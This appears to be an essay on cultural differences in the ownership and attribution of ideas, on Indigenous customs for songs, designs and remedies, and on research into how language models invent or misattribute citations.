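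Each participant read three stories and rated whether the man should be considered the owner of the idea, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 3.9 when he had created it, 2.5 when an unknown author had, and 2.7 when it was traditional. Ratings of whether he owned the tape or book itself varied much less, at 3.9, 3.5 and 3.6 respectively. Participants therefore generally distinguished between buying a recording and owning the song on it.

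The averages conceal large differences between the groups.

| Group | People | He created the idea | An unknown author created it | It was traditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 241 | 4.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Japan | 231 | 4.4 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| South Africa (Afrikaans) | 240 | 4.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| China | 275 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Morocco | 251 | 3.8 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| South Korea | 283 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
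| South Africa (isiZulu) | 242 | 3.9 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| South Africa (Sepedi) | 242 | 3.9 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Peru (Spanish) | 246 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| Peru (Shipibo) | 147 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Ecuador (Spanish) | 35 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Ecuador (Shiwiar) | 56 | 3.4 | 4.1 | 3.9 |

Americans distinguished most sharply between creating an idea and finding one. Chinese participants were almost as unwilling as Americans to say that the finder owned someone else's idea (2.0, compared with 1.8). They mostly agreed that a creator owns his own idea, so their low rating for the finder evidently didn't come from a belief that nobody can own ideas.

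Participants from the Shiwiar, an Indigenous people in the Ecuadorian Amazon, rated the finder higher than the creator. Espinoza suggests this may be related to how people in related groups in the region own, inherit and sell certain songs. The Shiwiar sample was small, so the exact figures are uncertain.

The answers from Spanish speakers in Peru are harder to explain. They were more willing to call the man the owner of a traditional idea he had found (3.7) than of one he had come up with himself (2.9). This may be a real cultural difference, but a result so unlike all the others could also come from a problem with the translation or the data, so it needs replication.

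To explain why people in China, the United States, Japan and South Korea tended to reserve ownership for creators, Espinoza points out that these countries produce the most patents. He acknowledges that he thought of this explanation after seeing the results. It does not fit the results especially well, since Moroccans and Afrikaans-speaking South Africans distinguished more sharply between creators and finders than South Koreans did.

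Participants also rated what the man should have the right to do with the idea. When an unknown author had created it, Americans rated the man's rights to make money from it 1.17 points lower than his rights to give it away or keep it to himself. The gap was 0.78 points in China and 0.40 in Japan. The isiZulu and Sepedi groups showed no clear gap, and the Shiwiar group rated the rights to make money 0.74 points higher. Brake and colleagues found that Americans dislike unearned rewards even when the author has given permission. Espinoza's results give reason to doubt that people everywhere feel this as strongly.

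The study is about ownership and rights, so it does not show how wrong people think it is to copy without credit. Nobody in the stories claims to have written another person's song. Someone could think the musician doesn't own the song and still not mind if he performs it without mentioning where it came from. The question closest to credit was whether he should be considered the song's creator, but neither of the chapter's two main analyses uses the answers.

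The groups also differed in average age, from about 23 among the Spanish speakers in Peru to about 47 among the Afrikaans speakers in South Africa, so some of the variation between groups may have little to do with culture.

In another chapter, Espinoza and Barrett looked at the rule that a thing belongs to whoever gets hold of it first. American children applied this rule to ideas when they gave the dragon song to Zack. Espinoza and Barrett asked American adults and adults from the Achuar, another Indigenous people in Ecuador, about hunted animals and land. They estimated that an American would name the first possessor as the owner 88% of the time for animals and 82% for land, compared with 58% and 45% for an Achuar adult. These are physical things, but if the rule is weaker in some cultures, people there may also apply it less often to ideas.

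### Why might a student copy without citing?

These differences matter at universities, where a student who borrows a passage without citing it can face a misconduct charge. Teachers and researchers have argued for decades about whether students from some cultures are more likely to do this, and if so, why.

Yi, Nemery and Dierickx (2020), in *Perceptions of plagiarism by biomedical researchers*, summarise one explanation based on memorisation. According to this argument, Chinese schools and examinations traditionally encouraged students to learn classic texts by heart and repeat them word for word, without much emphasis on citation. The idea of plagiarism developed in Europe after the Renaissance, when people began to value individual intellectual work more highly. Students who grew up with the Chinese tradition might therefore see nothing wrong in repeating an authority's words.

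*Listening to Undergraduate Chinese Students' Perspectives on Plagiarism* (Becker, 2016) retells a well-known story about a teacher in Hunan, China, who was marking essays and found a short biography of Abraham Lincoln in suspiciously correct English. A trainee teacher immediately recognised it as a passage from a high school textbook. But the student may have learned the passage by heart and written it out from memory instead of copying it from the book.

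Muehlfeld and Wang (2022), in *Intellectual Property Rights in China*, describe *linmo*, a technique in which Chinese artists develop their skills by copying masterpieces. They also report an argument that the Chinese idea of creativity has traditionally been broader than the modern Western one and leaves more room for refining existing work.

*The Fruits of Intellectual Labor* (Datig and Russell, 2015) cites a librarian in Qatar who similarly argues that people in traditional Arab culture pass on knowledge through poems, songs and stories, which involves repeating one another's words. It also cites a 2007 survey of international students at Boston College, most of whom said that plagiarism was not a big issue in their home countries. One defence of copying whole passages was that the people who did it had spent many hours in the library and deserved a reward for what they found.

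Even if these accounts of the traditions are accurate, they don't show that people in them approved of plagiarism. Espinoza notes that Chinese scholars often worked lines from Confucian texts into their own writing and thought it unnecessary to say where they came from. Readers who had memorised the same texts would have recognised the lines, so the writer would not have received false credit for them. An English novelist can use "to be or not to be" without naming Shakespeare for the same reason. But if a student pastes a paragraph from an obscure article into an essay, the reader will probably think the student wrote it. Someone could therefore consistently accept the scholars' unattributed lines and condemn the student's copying.

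Others, including the linguists Dilin Liu and Diane Pecorari, put more weight on language skill, training and unclear rules. Becker cites a study that found Chinese students struggled to organise English essays because their teachers had taught them to write sentences, but not paragraphs or whole essays. A student in that position may copy a paragraph out of desperation while knowing that it is wrong.

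Some critics also object to the cultural explanation on moral grounds. They think it reduces hundreds of millions of people to a single type, and a few call it racist. Bloch, in *Plagiarism across Cultures*, calls the topic a "minefield". There are also factual reasons for caution. Muehlfeld and Wang point out that intellectual property protection varies greatly between places with similar cultural roots. For example, critics have called enforcement in mainland China weak compared with Hong Kong and Singapore, and a shared Confucian heritage cannot explain that difference.

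Becker surveyed 29 Chinese students in an English writing course at the University of Illinois and interviewed eight of them. They generally said that plagiarism was wrong and wanted to avoid it, but they did not fully understand how American universities define it. Most found plagiarism harder to avoid because of their limited English, and none explicitly mentioned traditional Chinese culture as an influence.

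This is useful evidence about what confuses students, but weak evidence about what they privately believe. Eight people is a very small sample, and students have an obvious reason to tell a writing teacher at their university that they disapprove of plagiarism. People may also not notice how their upbringing has affected them.

The two explanations overlap, because what schools teach about citation is part of a country's culture. But they lead to different predictions about how quickly students can change. If students copy because they don't know the rules, a few weeks of teaching should help. If they deeply believe that words belong to everyone, they may learn to cite to pass a course but still think the rule is pointless.

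### What do researchers count as plagiarism?

Feng, Zhou and Xiao (2025), in *Get the root of research misconduct*, assume that culture significantly shapes how scientists see misconduct, and review earlier work to identify the cultural factors involved. A direct comparison of scientists' judgments offers only limited support for this assumption.

Yi and colleagues surveyed biomedical researchers at leading universities, 826 in Europe and 204 in China, and asked them which of various practices were plagiarism. The table gives the percentage who considered each practice plagiarism.

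| Practice | Europe | China |
|---|---|---|
| Copying text from a publication without crediting the source | 99% | 94% |
| Copying text from an online source without crediting it | 97% | 88% |
| Using ideas from a publication without crediting the source | 67% | 66% |
| Using someone's text with permission but without credit | 69% | 61% |
| Copying text with credit but without quotation marks | 52% | 36% |
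| Republishing one's own work in another language without crediting the source | 68% | 50% |
| Paying someone to write a paper without making them an author | 34% | 52% |
| Having someone write a paper for free without making them an author | 46% | 64% |

Nearly everyone in both regions recognised the plainest form of plagiarism. Yi and colleagues emphasise that the share who did not was about five times as large in China (6.4%, compared with 1.3%), but this ratio can obscure how small both shares were.

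Researchers' views on using someone's ideas without credit were almost identical across regions. About a third in each region did not consider it plagiarism, even though standard definitions of research misconduct include it.

The Chinese researchers were less strict about quotation marks and about reusing their own work, but stricter about ghostwriting, paid or unpaid. Someone who accepts the reputational account might consider ghostwriting the more important matter, since it gives a paper's named authors credit for writing they didn't do, while readers can still trace a passage that has a citation but no quotation marks. These differences don't support ranking either region as more tolerant of plagiarism overall.

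A follow-up article, *Do biomedical researchers differ in their perceptions of plagiarism across Europe?*, compared the Chinese answers with those from different parts of Europe. The Nordic researchers differed most from the Chinese. But the Chinese were more likely than southern Europeans to call it plagiarism to use someone's text with permission but without credit. The table's average for Europe doesn't show these regional differences, and on this question, whether the Chinese or the Europeans look stricter depends on the region.

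The survey's main weakness is its low response rate. Yi and colleagues received usable answers from only 5.6% of the European researchers they contacted and 2.1% of the Chinese ones, and people who care about research ethics may have been more likely to reply. In each region, more than 60% of those who answered had also spent over six months doing research abroad. Both problems could make the regions look more alike than they are.

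### Do international students plagiarise more?

Rates of plagiarism are poor evidence of what people believe, because students often do things they think are wrong. But the cultural explanation for plagiarism predicts that students from some countries will plagiarise more, and researchers in Australia have tested that prediction.

In a review of the evidence for Australia's higher education regulator, Guy Curtis of the University of Western Australia cited several studies, some of which he co-wrote, that found no difference in plagiarism between local and international students. Two large Australian studies found that international students were more likely to engage in contract cheating, which means getting someone else to do an assignment. But in both, speaking English as an additional language predicted cheating better than being an international student did. This fits the view that people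 cheat because writing in a second language is hard.

Curtis's answer to whether international students cheat more is "No!", which is stronger than his evidence supports. Later in the same overview, he accepts that they may sometimes have higher rates of misconduct, and notes that universities still bring a disproportionate number of cases against them. This may be partly because they are easier to catch. A copied paragraph of polished English is easier to notice in an essay by someone still learning the language than in one by a native speaker.

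He also cites research in which international students often adapted to local expectations within a semester. This is consistent with many of them having lacked training, though some may have adapted without changing their minds.

Datig and Russell's survey gives some idea of what students think after this training. It covered 178 students at New York University's campus in Abu Dhabi, who came from almost every part of the world. About 80% agreed at least somewhat that anyone quoting from their research papers should give them credit, and 97% agreed that the rights of people who create artistic works deserve protection. They were more divided over whether copyright law hurts creativity, with 31% agreeing and 55% disagreeing.

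Most of these students felt they had understood the subject before they arrived, usually because their schools had taught it. One said that high school had "pounded it in". The students are hardly typical of their home countries, since they chose an American university, and Datig and Russell did not compare regions. But the survey shows that people from very different places can end up with similar views about credit. Some students said their views changed when they or their friends began to produce creative work, which suggests that experience as an author may matter too.

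### Are the differences between countries larger than those within them?

One way to answer this is to measure the share of variation in people's answers that comes from differences between countries. That share would be 100% if people within each country all gave the same answer but countries differed, and 0% if every country had the same mix of answers.

In Yi and colleagues' survey, whether a researcher works in Europe or China makes little difference, accounting for at most about 3% of the variation on any question. In Mandel and colleagues' main study, being American or Chinese accounts for about 6% of the variation in students' overall ratings. It accounts for about 15% in their ratings of people who take property for their own benefit, where the two groups disagreed most.

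The differences in Espinoza's study are larger. Differences between its 12 groups account for about 15% of the variation in whether people thought a man owns an idea he created, and nearly a quarter when he had only found it. These effects are substantial by the standards of psychology, and they come from the study with the widest range of cultures. Comparisons between American and Chinese students, or between researchers at leading universities, may therefore understate how much people around the world disagree.

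Some of the remaining variation comes from participants answering carelessly or misreading a question, rather than from disagreement within countries. People in the same group also rated different things, such as a song or a remedy. With better measurements, culture would probably account for somewhat more of the variation, but people within each of these groups clearly hold a wide range of views.

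Judgments can also differ more within a country than between countries. When the man in Espinoza's stories had found an unknown author's idea, Afrikaans speakers in South Africa gave him an average ownership rating of 2.3, while isiZulu and Sepedi speakers gave him 3.4. That gap is more than five times the one between the United States and China, so a developer who chose an AI model's defaults by country would miss some of the largest differences in the data.

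## How do societies control songs, designs and remedies without copyright law?

Many societies control songs, designs and remedies by limiting who may learn, use or see them. The owner of a song may teach it only to a relative or a buyer, and a clan may show its designs only to people with the right to see them. Naming the owner usually doesn't make up for breaking such a rule.

Researchers disagree about whether rules like these count as intellectual property. Darcy and colleagues write that they know of "no evidence of IP norms in small-scale societies". They infer that lawmakers designed intellectual property law to encourage innovation, and they trace it back only about seven centuries, to cases such as a right that Florence granted the architect Filippo Brunelleschi in 1421. But in 1928 the anthropologist Robert Lowie described "incorporeal property" in such societies, meaning things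 people owned that had no physical form, such as songs.

The two sides partly mean different things by property. Darcy and colleagues mean laws that reward creators with a temporary monopoly, and none of the customs described below works quite like that. Anthropologists use the word more loosely, for any recognised right to keep others from using something. One village in the Ecuadorian Amazon is enough to show that the denial is mistaken in that looser sense. The inference about the law could still be correct, since European lawmakers could have started from scratch even if people elsewhere had owned songs for centuries.

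### Achuar hunting and gardening songs

The last chapter of Espinoza's dissertation describes 13 months of fieldwork, spread over several years from 2017, in an Achuar village of about 25 families. Espinoza changed the names of the village and everyone in it.

The Achuar sing magical songs called *anent* to bring animals to a hunter, make a garden grow or win back a loved one. Each *anent* belongs to a person or a family, unlike myths, which belong to the whole community. People usually sing them in a whisper or silently, so that nobody overhears. A mother normally teaches hers to a daughter or daughter-in-law, and a father to a son or son-in-law. The learner drinks tobacco water and memorizes the song by going over it with its owner.

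Owners can also sell their songs. Don, the village's founder, had traded hunting songs for a shotgun and for a canoe motor. He said that the man who gave the shotgun hunted well afterwards, but the other buyer didn't, because he had not taken the time to learn the song correctly. Don also said that owners kept their songs secret because a song stops working if everyone knows it, and the animals no longer come.

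Darcy and colleagues start from the premise that an idea can spread without its owner losing it. Anyone who shares Don's belief would reject that premise, because they think a hunting song, like a comedian's joke, is worth less once other people have heard it, and that crediting Don would not bring the animals back.

Espinoza found little direct enforcement. Don said that other Achuar used to think that someone who let their songs become known had lost their power, but several villagers insisted that all Achuar may do as they like with their own songs. Owners mostly protect their songs by being careful. Don sang one of his for Espinoza but wouldn't say which it was. He changed the subject when his son-in-law, who belongs to a different Indigenous people, came into the room.

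### The recording of Maria's songs

Later, an outsider came to the village with González, an Achuar man who lived in the city. They filmed Maria, the oldest woman in the area, singing her garden songs and telling myths. Maria had not wanted Espinoza to record her. Her son Yakobo at first thought Espinoza had recorded her anyway, and asked for the recordings back.

Yakobo's main complaint was that the visitors had paid neither his mother nor the community. He said they didn't have to pay, but that it would have been the right thing to do, especially if they meant to put the songs on the internet to attract tourists. He assumed the songs had ended up online, but he didn't know. After Maria died in 2020, he also regretted that the visitors had not given the family a copy. His sisters had learned some of the songs, but he thought these had less power, partly because nobody knew exactly what Maria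 had been thinking when she sang them.

Yakobo laughed at Don's warning that songs fail once outsiders know them. He said outsiders lack the training to use the songs, and that sharing them might bring visitors and money. Don didn't object to Achuar people posting their own songs. The villagers were more concerned about who shared the songs. Adrian, then the village president, said González had no right to collect other people's songs because he had no land or community and had worked with oil companies. González saw no problem with filming his own songs, saying, "It's my knowledge to share!"

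Adrian later suggested a compromise: the Achuar could charge visitors for a performance, as musicians do, and only the Achuar could record or distribute the songs. His wife, Lilly, sighed and walked out, apparently in disagreement.

None of these people complained that Maria had gone without credit. If the video had named her, Yakobo would still have wanted payment and a copy, and Adrian would still have objected to González. But these are the views of a few people in one village, mostly men. Local customs made it hard for Espinoza to interview women, although the garden songs belong to them.

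### Yolngu clan designs

Yolngu clans in northern Australia hold designs that they connect with ancestral beings and particular places. In *Indigenous ‘Intellectual Property’*, Mazzola describes how one community used these designs in a land dispute. In 1968 the government had set aside a large area for a mining company, and the Yolngu who lived there sued.

While preparing the case, they led the anthropologist William Stanner to a patch of jungle and told him to keep his eyes on the ground. When they let him look up, he saw the clan's *rangga*, sacred objects that carry ancestral designs and normally appear only in secret ceremonies. One of the men told him, "now you understand". Stanner concluded that the objects were, in a sense, the clan's title deeds.

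The judge, Richard Blackburn, ruled in 1971 that the clans' relationship to the land had too little in common with property, as he understood the word, for the law to recognise it. His understanding of "property" helped a mining company keep its lease.

Australian courts later recognised part of a clan's interest in a design. John Bulun Bulun, an artist from the Ganalbingu, a Yolngu people, painted magpie geese and water lilies at a waterhole sacred to his clan. The company R & T Textiles imported cloth printed with the picture, without permission. Bulun Bulun sued for copyright infringement, which the company admitted. Another Ganalbingu man, George Milpurrurru, argued on the clan's behalf that the clan had rights in the painting too.

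In *Bulun Bulun v R & T Textiles* (1998), the Federal Court decided that the clan did not own the copyright, but that Bulun Bulun owed the clan a fiduciary duty, the kind of loyalty a trustee owes to the people whose money they manage. He could not exploit the painting in ways that broke the clan's law, and he had to take reasonable steps against anyone who copied it unlawfully. Since he had already sued, the clan needed no further remedy. If he had refused, the clan might have been able to take action itself.

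Copyright protects the clan only indirectly, through one artist's rights in one painting. The protection ends when that copyright expires, and a centuries-old design has no copyright to begin with. Imitators can also avoid copying any particular picture. *Can Culture Be Copyrighted?* (Brown, 1998) cites a report that after Aboriginal artists won copyright cases, T-shirt makers switched to imitating the general style of their work.

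### Secrets and the Zia sun

Some communities restrict knowledge mainly to keep it from their own members or from other Indigenous groups. Brown describes research by Elizabeth Brandt at Taos Pueblo in New Mexico, where people keep religious knowledge from visitors and object to anyone recording it. Brandt argued that they do this mainly to stop the knowledge from getting back to members of the Pueblo who have no right to it. Remote Aboriginal communities asked the South Australian Museum never to put an Aboriginal person in charge of its room of secret objects, because they didn't want men from other groups to see the objects.

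Attribution doesn't address such concerns. Early in the twentieth century, the anthropologist A. M. Tozzer drew copies of Navajo dry paintings, which the Navajo destroy at the end of a healing ritual. The drawings went to a Harvard museum and appeared in a book. A historian or an AI model that reproduced one today with an accurate citation would still be showing people an image that the ritual's participants had meant to destroy.

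New Mexico's flag is another example. It shows a red sun with rays in four directions, a symbol of Zia Pueblo. The state has used the symbol on its flags since 1925, and later put it on licence plates and official stationery. The state openly acknowledges where the symbol comes from, and its official salute to the flag calls it "the Zia symbol".

In the 1990s Zia Pueblo asked New Mexico to pay damages for using the Pueblo's sun symbol on the state flag without permission. Brown reports that the legislature refused to pay but authorised a formal apology. He asked the Pueblo's governor for its side and got no reply, so he inferred its reasons. He notes that the flag doesn't stop anyone at Zia from using the sun in art or ritual, but he thinks people who believe the design has power of its own could find its everyday use insulting, or even dangerous.

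The Pueblo objected that the state had used its sun symbol without permission, and it asked for money. False credit cannot explain this complaint, since nobody thinks the state designed the symbol. An apology provides neither permission nor money, though it is at least an admission that the state did something wrong.

### Remedies and patents

Songs, designs, stories and remedies that a community holds and passes down are often called traditional knowledge. Healers can protect remedies by keeping them secret, much as the Achuar protect songs. In *Saving or Enslaving*, Napier (1994) compares secret magic to a patented invention, because its owner shares it only with people who have negotiated for it. But a healer who tells a visiting researcher about a plant has no legal power to stop others from using that knowledge, whereas a patent owner keeps that power even after publishing the invention.

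Patents are a poor fit for these remedies. Napier explains that to be patented, an invention must be new, useful and not obvious to someone with ordinary skill in the field. A cure that a whole village knows may not count as new or non-obvious. An anthropologist who publishes the cure, even with good intentions, can also make it unpatentable.

A patent applicant must also identify exactly what works. Napier imagines a heart remedy that contains the drug atropine and is prepared by a recipe that includes boiling a dog's leg. The healer may know that the whole recipe helps, but a patent application has to leave out the leg. A chemist who isolates a new compound from a traditional remedy can therefore patent it, while the people who led the chemist to it get nothing.

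Paying the community also raises problems. One healer may have inherited the knowledge and kept it from everyone else, and the neighbours may regard that person as a rascal. Napier doubts that any law can resolve these problems from a distance and has more faith in long-term relationships between researchers and the people they learn from.

In May 2024, the member states of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, adopted a treaty that addresses part of the problem. If an invention is based on genetic resources, such as a medicinal plant, the patent applicant must disclose the country the resources came from. If it is based on traditional knowledge about those resources, the applicant must name the Indigenous people or local community that provided the knowledge. An applicant who doesn't know must say so. The treaty takes effect three months after 15 countries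 or other eligible parties have joined.

The treaty is essentially a rule about attribution. It doesn't require the applicant to get the community's consent or share any profits, though disclosure could help a community find out about a patent and challenge it under other laws. Countries that join may cancel a patent for failure to disclose the source only if the applicant meant to deceive. Because the treaty is about patents, it would not have helped Maria's family or Zia Pueblo.

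### Should a group own its culture?

Some Indigenous groups have asked for much more. In 1995 a group of Apache tribes demanded control over all "images, text, ceremonies, music, songs, stories, symbols, beliefs, customs, ideas" relating to the Apache. Brown takes this demand to cover anthropologists' notes and Hollywood films such as *Fort Apache*.

Brown supports paying Indigenous people when businesses use their music, art or scientific knowledge, but he opposes making whole cultures into property. Cultures have no clear edges, so it is hard to say who would own what. Borrowing an example from the anthropologist Philippe Descola, Brown says it would be absurd for software companies to owe Greece money for using logic because the ancient Greeks developed the syllogism, a form of logical argument. In a reply to Brown, the anthropologist Fernando Santos Granero asks which of the many Amazonian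 peoples who use the hallucinogenic vine ayahuasca would own the rights to it.

Brown also worries about free speech. The Church of Scientology has used copyright to pursue people who posted its secret texts online, including some of its critics. Brown doesn't consider the Church's claims morally equal to those of the Apache, but he expects powerful organisations to exploit any law that lets a group own ideas forever. Large companies could afford to sue, and a young African musician might lose a lawsuit for sounding too much like Michael Jackson.

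Several of the scholars who replied thought Brown had argued against an easy position. The legal scholar and anthropologist Rosemary Coombe pointed out that property need not mean total control, and that democracies already protect trade secrets and confidential information. Darrell Posey added that many Indigenous groups reject the idea of property altogether. These groups describe the people who use a song or design as its "trustees" or "stewards", on behalf of ancestors or future generations, and they worry more about companies' patents than about copyright.

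These replies weaken Brown's case against narrow rights, such as a family's right to keep a song from being recorded, but they give less support to a right over every idea and image connected with a people. L. R. Hiatt, who sided with Brown, warned that such a broad right would let a group's leaders silence its dissenters. Taos makes this worry more plausible, because Brandt found that secrecy there also helps maintain the religious hierarchy.

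Brown prefers negotiation. In the 1990s the Hopi asked museums to close their records to anyone without the tribe's written permission. Brown wrote to 16 American museums and archives about this, and none of the eight that answered had closed a collection. Several had marked material as sensitive and encouraged researchers to contact the tribe first. This partly respects the Hopi's wishes but leaves the final decision with the museum and the researcher.

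Gordon (2025), in *Natural Rights and Ancestral Writings*, is more sympathetic to legal rights. Stephen Munzer and Kal Raustiala argue that strong protection for traditional knowledge would give Indigenous groups a privilege that nobody else has. Gordon replies that treating people equally doesn't always mean treating them identically. If someone receives a credible death threat, the police should give that person more protection than everyone else, because everyone has an equal right to be safe.

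Gordon judges which rights would be fair by using the philosopher John Locke's idea that people could claim things from nature if they left "enough, and as good" for others. Keeping a tourist out of a secret ceremony does no harm, because the tourist is no worse off than if the ceremony didn't exist. But once a song or image is public, people build on it in their own thinking and work, so taking it away would hurt them. Gordon therefore suggests that protection might weaken as a work spreads, instead of ending on a fixed date.

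This rule would strongly protect a song that only Maria's family had heard, but give much less protection to the Zia sun, which New Mexicans have used for a century. That seems unfair to the Pueblo, because the state made the symbol so familiar by using it without permission. The rule would need an exception for works that spread without permission, or it would reward whoever copied them most widely.

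Gordon sees other limits too. American courts protect parody, even of sacred things, and try not to take sides in religious disputes. They would also be reluctant to enforce a custom that kept women from owning or seeing a design. Her main example is from Chinua Achebe's novel *Things Fall Apart*, in which a Christian convert tears the mask off a man who represents an ancestral spirit. To the clan, he has killed the spirit. Gordon doubts that giving the clan a right to decide who may look at the mask would have helped. A law that kept everyone else away from the mask could have barred some villagers from much of their own village during a procession. She suggests that customary law or mediation might handle such conflicts better than a court, and she doubts that money could make up for the loss.

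## Can a model tell where its words and ideas came from?

An Achuar woman who sings a garden song knows whose song it was because its owner taught it to her. A model that answers from training memory usually has no record of where it learned something. It names many sources correctly, but it produces the names the same way as the rest of its answer, and it can just as fluently name a source that doesn't exist. Looking up documents while answering helps a great deal, but models still often cite pages that don't support what they wrote.

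### Why training memory loses track of sources

A language model contains billions of numbers, called weights, which together determine what text it is likely to produce next. Suppose the training data include Noga Alon's paper on codes. During training, the model predicts each small piece of the paper from the text before it. After each batch of predictions, a program adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct pieces more likely. It then adjusts the same weights again for other documents.

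This procedure does not record which document caused which adjustment. Lecture notes and later papers about similar codes change many of the weights that Alon's paper changed, and the finished model contains only the combined result.

The model can still learn that Alon wrote the paper, because his name is part of the text. But it learns this separately from the argument several pages later. Thousands of documents mention that Darwin proposed natural selection, so a model learns that connection well, but it may not learn who proved a particular theorem about codes as well, because far fewer documents mention it.

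When a user asks for a reference, a model without a search tool generates one the way it generates any other sentence. It writes a likely surname, then a likely title and a likely journal. If the real reference appeared often enough in training, these parts may all be correct. Otherwise they may be plausible but belong to no actual paper. For example, GPT-5 cited a nonexistent online exchange to Guruswami and Gopalan.

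### Is this like cryptomnesia?

People lose track of sources too. In cryptomnesia, a person remembers an idea but mistakes it for a new one. In 1976 a US judge decided that this had happened to George Harrison, whose song "My Sweet Lord" has much the same melody as the Chiffons' "He's So Fine". The judge accepted that Harrison had not copied deliberately, but still found that he had infringed copyright. Psychologists can produce the same mistake in the laboratory. For example, people take turns naming musical instruments, and when they later try to think of new ones, some repeat one that someone else had named.

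Like Harrison, a model that reproduces Alon's proof without his name has kept the content but not the source. However, human memory normally keeps some record of where an idea came from, and cryptomnesia is a lapse in that record. Harrison had heard "He's So Fine" on particular occasions, and a friend might have reminded him of one. Training doesn't leave a model with separate memories of reading each document, so a missing source is the normal result.

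Harrison also believed he had composed the tune, whereas a model usually presents an idea without attributing it to anyone. And models often cite sources that never existed, which is the opposite mistake to cryptomnesia.

These differences affect who is responsible. Harrison could not have known which tune he would forget hearing, but a developer knows in advance that a model will regularly lose track of sources. The developer can give the model a search tool or train it to admit when it has no reliable reference.

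### References from memory

*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test of whether models can supply references from memory. The researchers took 69 passages from biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked 26 models released between March 2023 and May 2026 to supply it without searching the web.

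Of the 24,518 responses, 55% gave a paper that Topaz and colleagues could not find in any of four large databases. Only 15% were correct in every detail they checked. The five models released in 2026 did better, with 35% of their references invented and 32% fully correct. The rates of invented references may be higher than in ordinary use, because 50 of the passages originally cited an invented paper, and there may have been no obvious real paper to cite instead.

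The errors look like what we would expect from generated text. When a model named a real paper and gave a working identifier, the journal was right 97% of the time and the year 96%, but the author list only 52%. Usually the model got the first author right and made up the others. The models also hardly ever repeated the invented references that had appeared in print, so they were mostly making up new ones.

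Some models declined to answer. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 52% of its responses, explaining that it could not supply reliable details. It invented a reference in 10% of all its responses, the lowest rate of any model, but in 21% of those where it gave an answer. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate of fully correct references, at 55%.

Authors don't always catch these errors. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarises an audit of about 2.5 million biomedical papers, which found that one in 2,828 papers from 2023 had at least one invented reference, compared with one in 277 from early 2026. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found nearly 300 papers with invented references at three leading language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference.

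Counts of invented citations depend heavily on the detector, because a real paper that is missing from a database looks like an invented one. In *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026), the measured error rate for AI-written legal citations fell from 15–21% to 0.1–1.1% when the researchers checked the same text against a fuller database. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of the references in a group of AI survey papers were invented. The corrected version, based on a recheck of the papers' source files, put the figure at about 0.14%.

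In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for 111 million references from four collections of papers. They treated the share of pre-ChatGPT references they could not find as ordinary error. From the increase since then, they estimated that the 2025 papers in these collections would contain about 147,000 invented references. That is a small share of all references, between 0.2% and 1.9% in August 2025, depending on the collection.

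An invented reference can also give a real person false credit. The named authors whom Zhao and colleagues could match to real researchers had published 69% more papers than those credited in comparable real references, and were somewhat more likely to have male names. Nobody loses credit for a paper that was never written, but a reader may think a well-known scientist did more than they did.

The real references in the affected papers also favoured prominent researchers. If AI models suggested many of those references, this pattern could matter more than the invented references, because there are far more real ones and no database check would flag them.

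### What retrieval changes

The documents a model retrieves usually come with a title or link, so it can copy the source's name instead of generating it from memory. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), 11 models chose about ten references each from records they were shown. No model made up more than 1.2% of its references on average, and five made up none. The task was easier than the one Topaz and colleagues set, but the difference in the rate of made-up references is very large.

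Retrieval helps only if the model uses it. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) describes how *Wired* asked several AI products about the capture of Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro shortly after it happened. Some gave wildly inaccurate answers, although such tools can in theory look up the news.

Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) point out in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* that a model can also have a document in its context and still write from what it learned in training. Citing that document would then mislead readers about where the words came from, even if the document says the same thing.

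This is more likely when a system writes its answer first, possibly from memory, and then searches for pages that support it than when it reads the documents first and cites them as it makes each claim. Suppose a model writes out Alon's argument from memory and then finds lecture notes that repeat it without mentioning him. Citing the notes would let readers check the mathematics, but it would give Alon no credit and might give some to the lecturer.

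Citing while writing doesn't guarantee the right credit either, because the search might have turned up the lecture notes. To credit Alon, the model would have to look for the earliest source as well as a supporting one.

### Citation recall and precision

Researchers often measure citation recall, the share of claims that their citations support, and citation precision, the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to. Suppose an answer makes ten claims and has eight citations, as follows.

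| Number of claims | Citations | Do the cited pages support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | One each | Yes |
| 2 | One each | No |
| 1 | Two | One does and the other doesn't |
| 3 | None | – |

Citations support five of the ten claims, so recall is 50%. Five of the eight citations support their claim, so precision is 62.5%.

A developer who looked at only one of these numbers could easily be misled. Deleting the three bad citations would raise precision to 100%, although half the claims would still have no support. Attaching a dozen pages to every claim might raise recall, but readers would have to search through many irrelevant pages.

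Neither measure shows whether the right person gets the credit. An answer that cited only websites that had copied a reporter's article could score 100% on both.

### How well do models cite with search?

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models that searched the web and wrote reports with links. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic. But the page supported the specific claim only 39% to 77% of the time, depending on the model. This last percentage is close to a measure of precision.

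Those figures may be a little too harsh. When several sentences came before a single link, Onweller and colleagues counted the link as a citation for all of them, even though it may have applied only to the last. The researchers also used another AI model to make the judgments, after checking a sample of its work by hand.

More searching made the citations less accurate. When Onweller and colleagues let models use their tools up to 150 times instead of 2, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and were on topic. The researchers suspect that models mix up facts from different pages when they have too many to combine.

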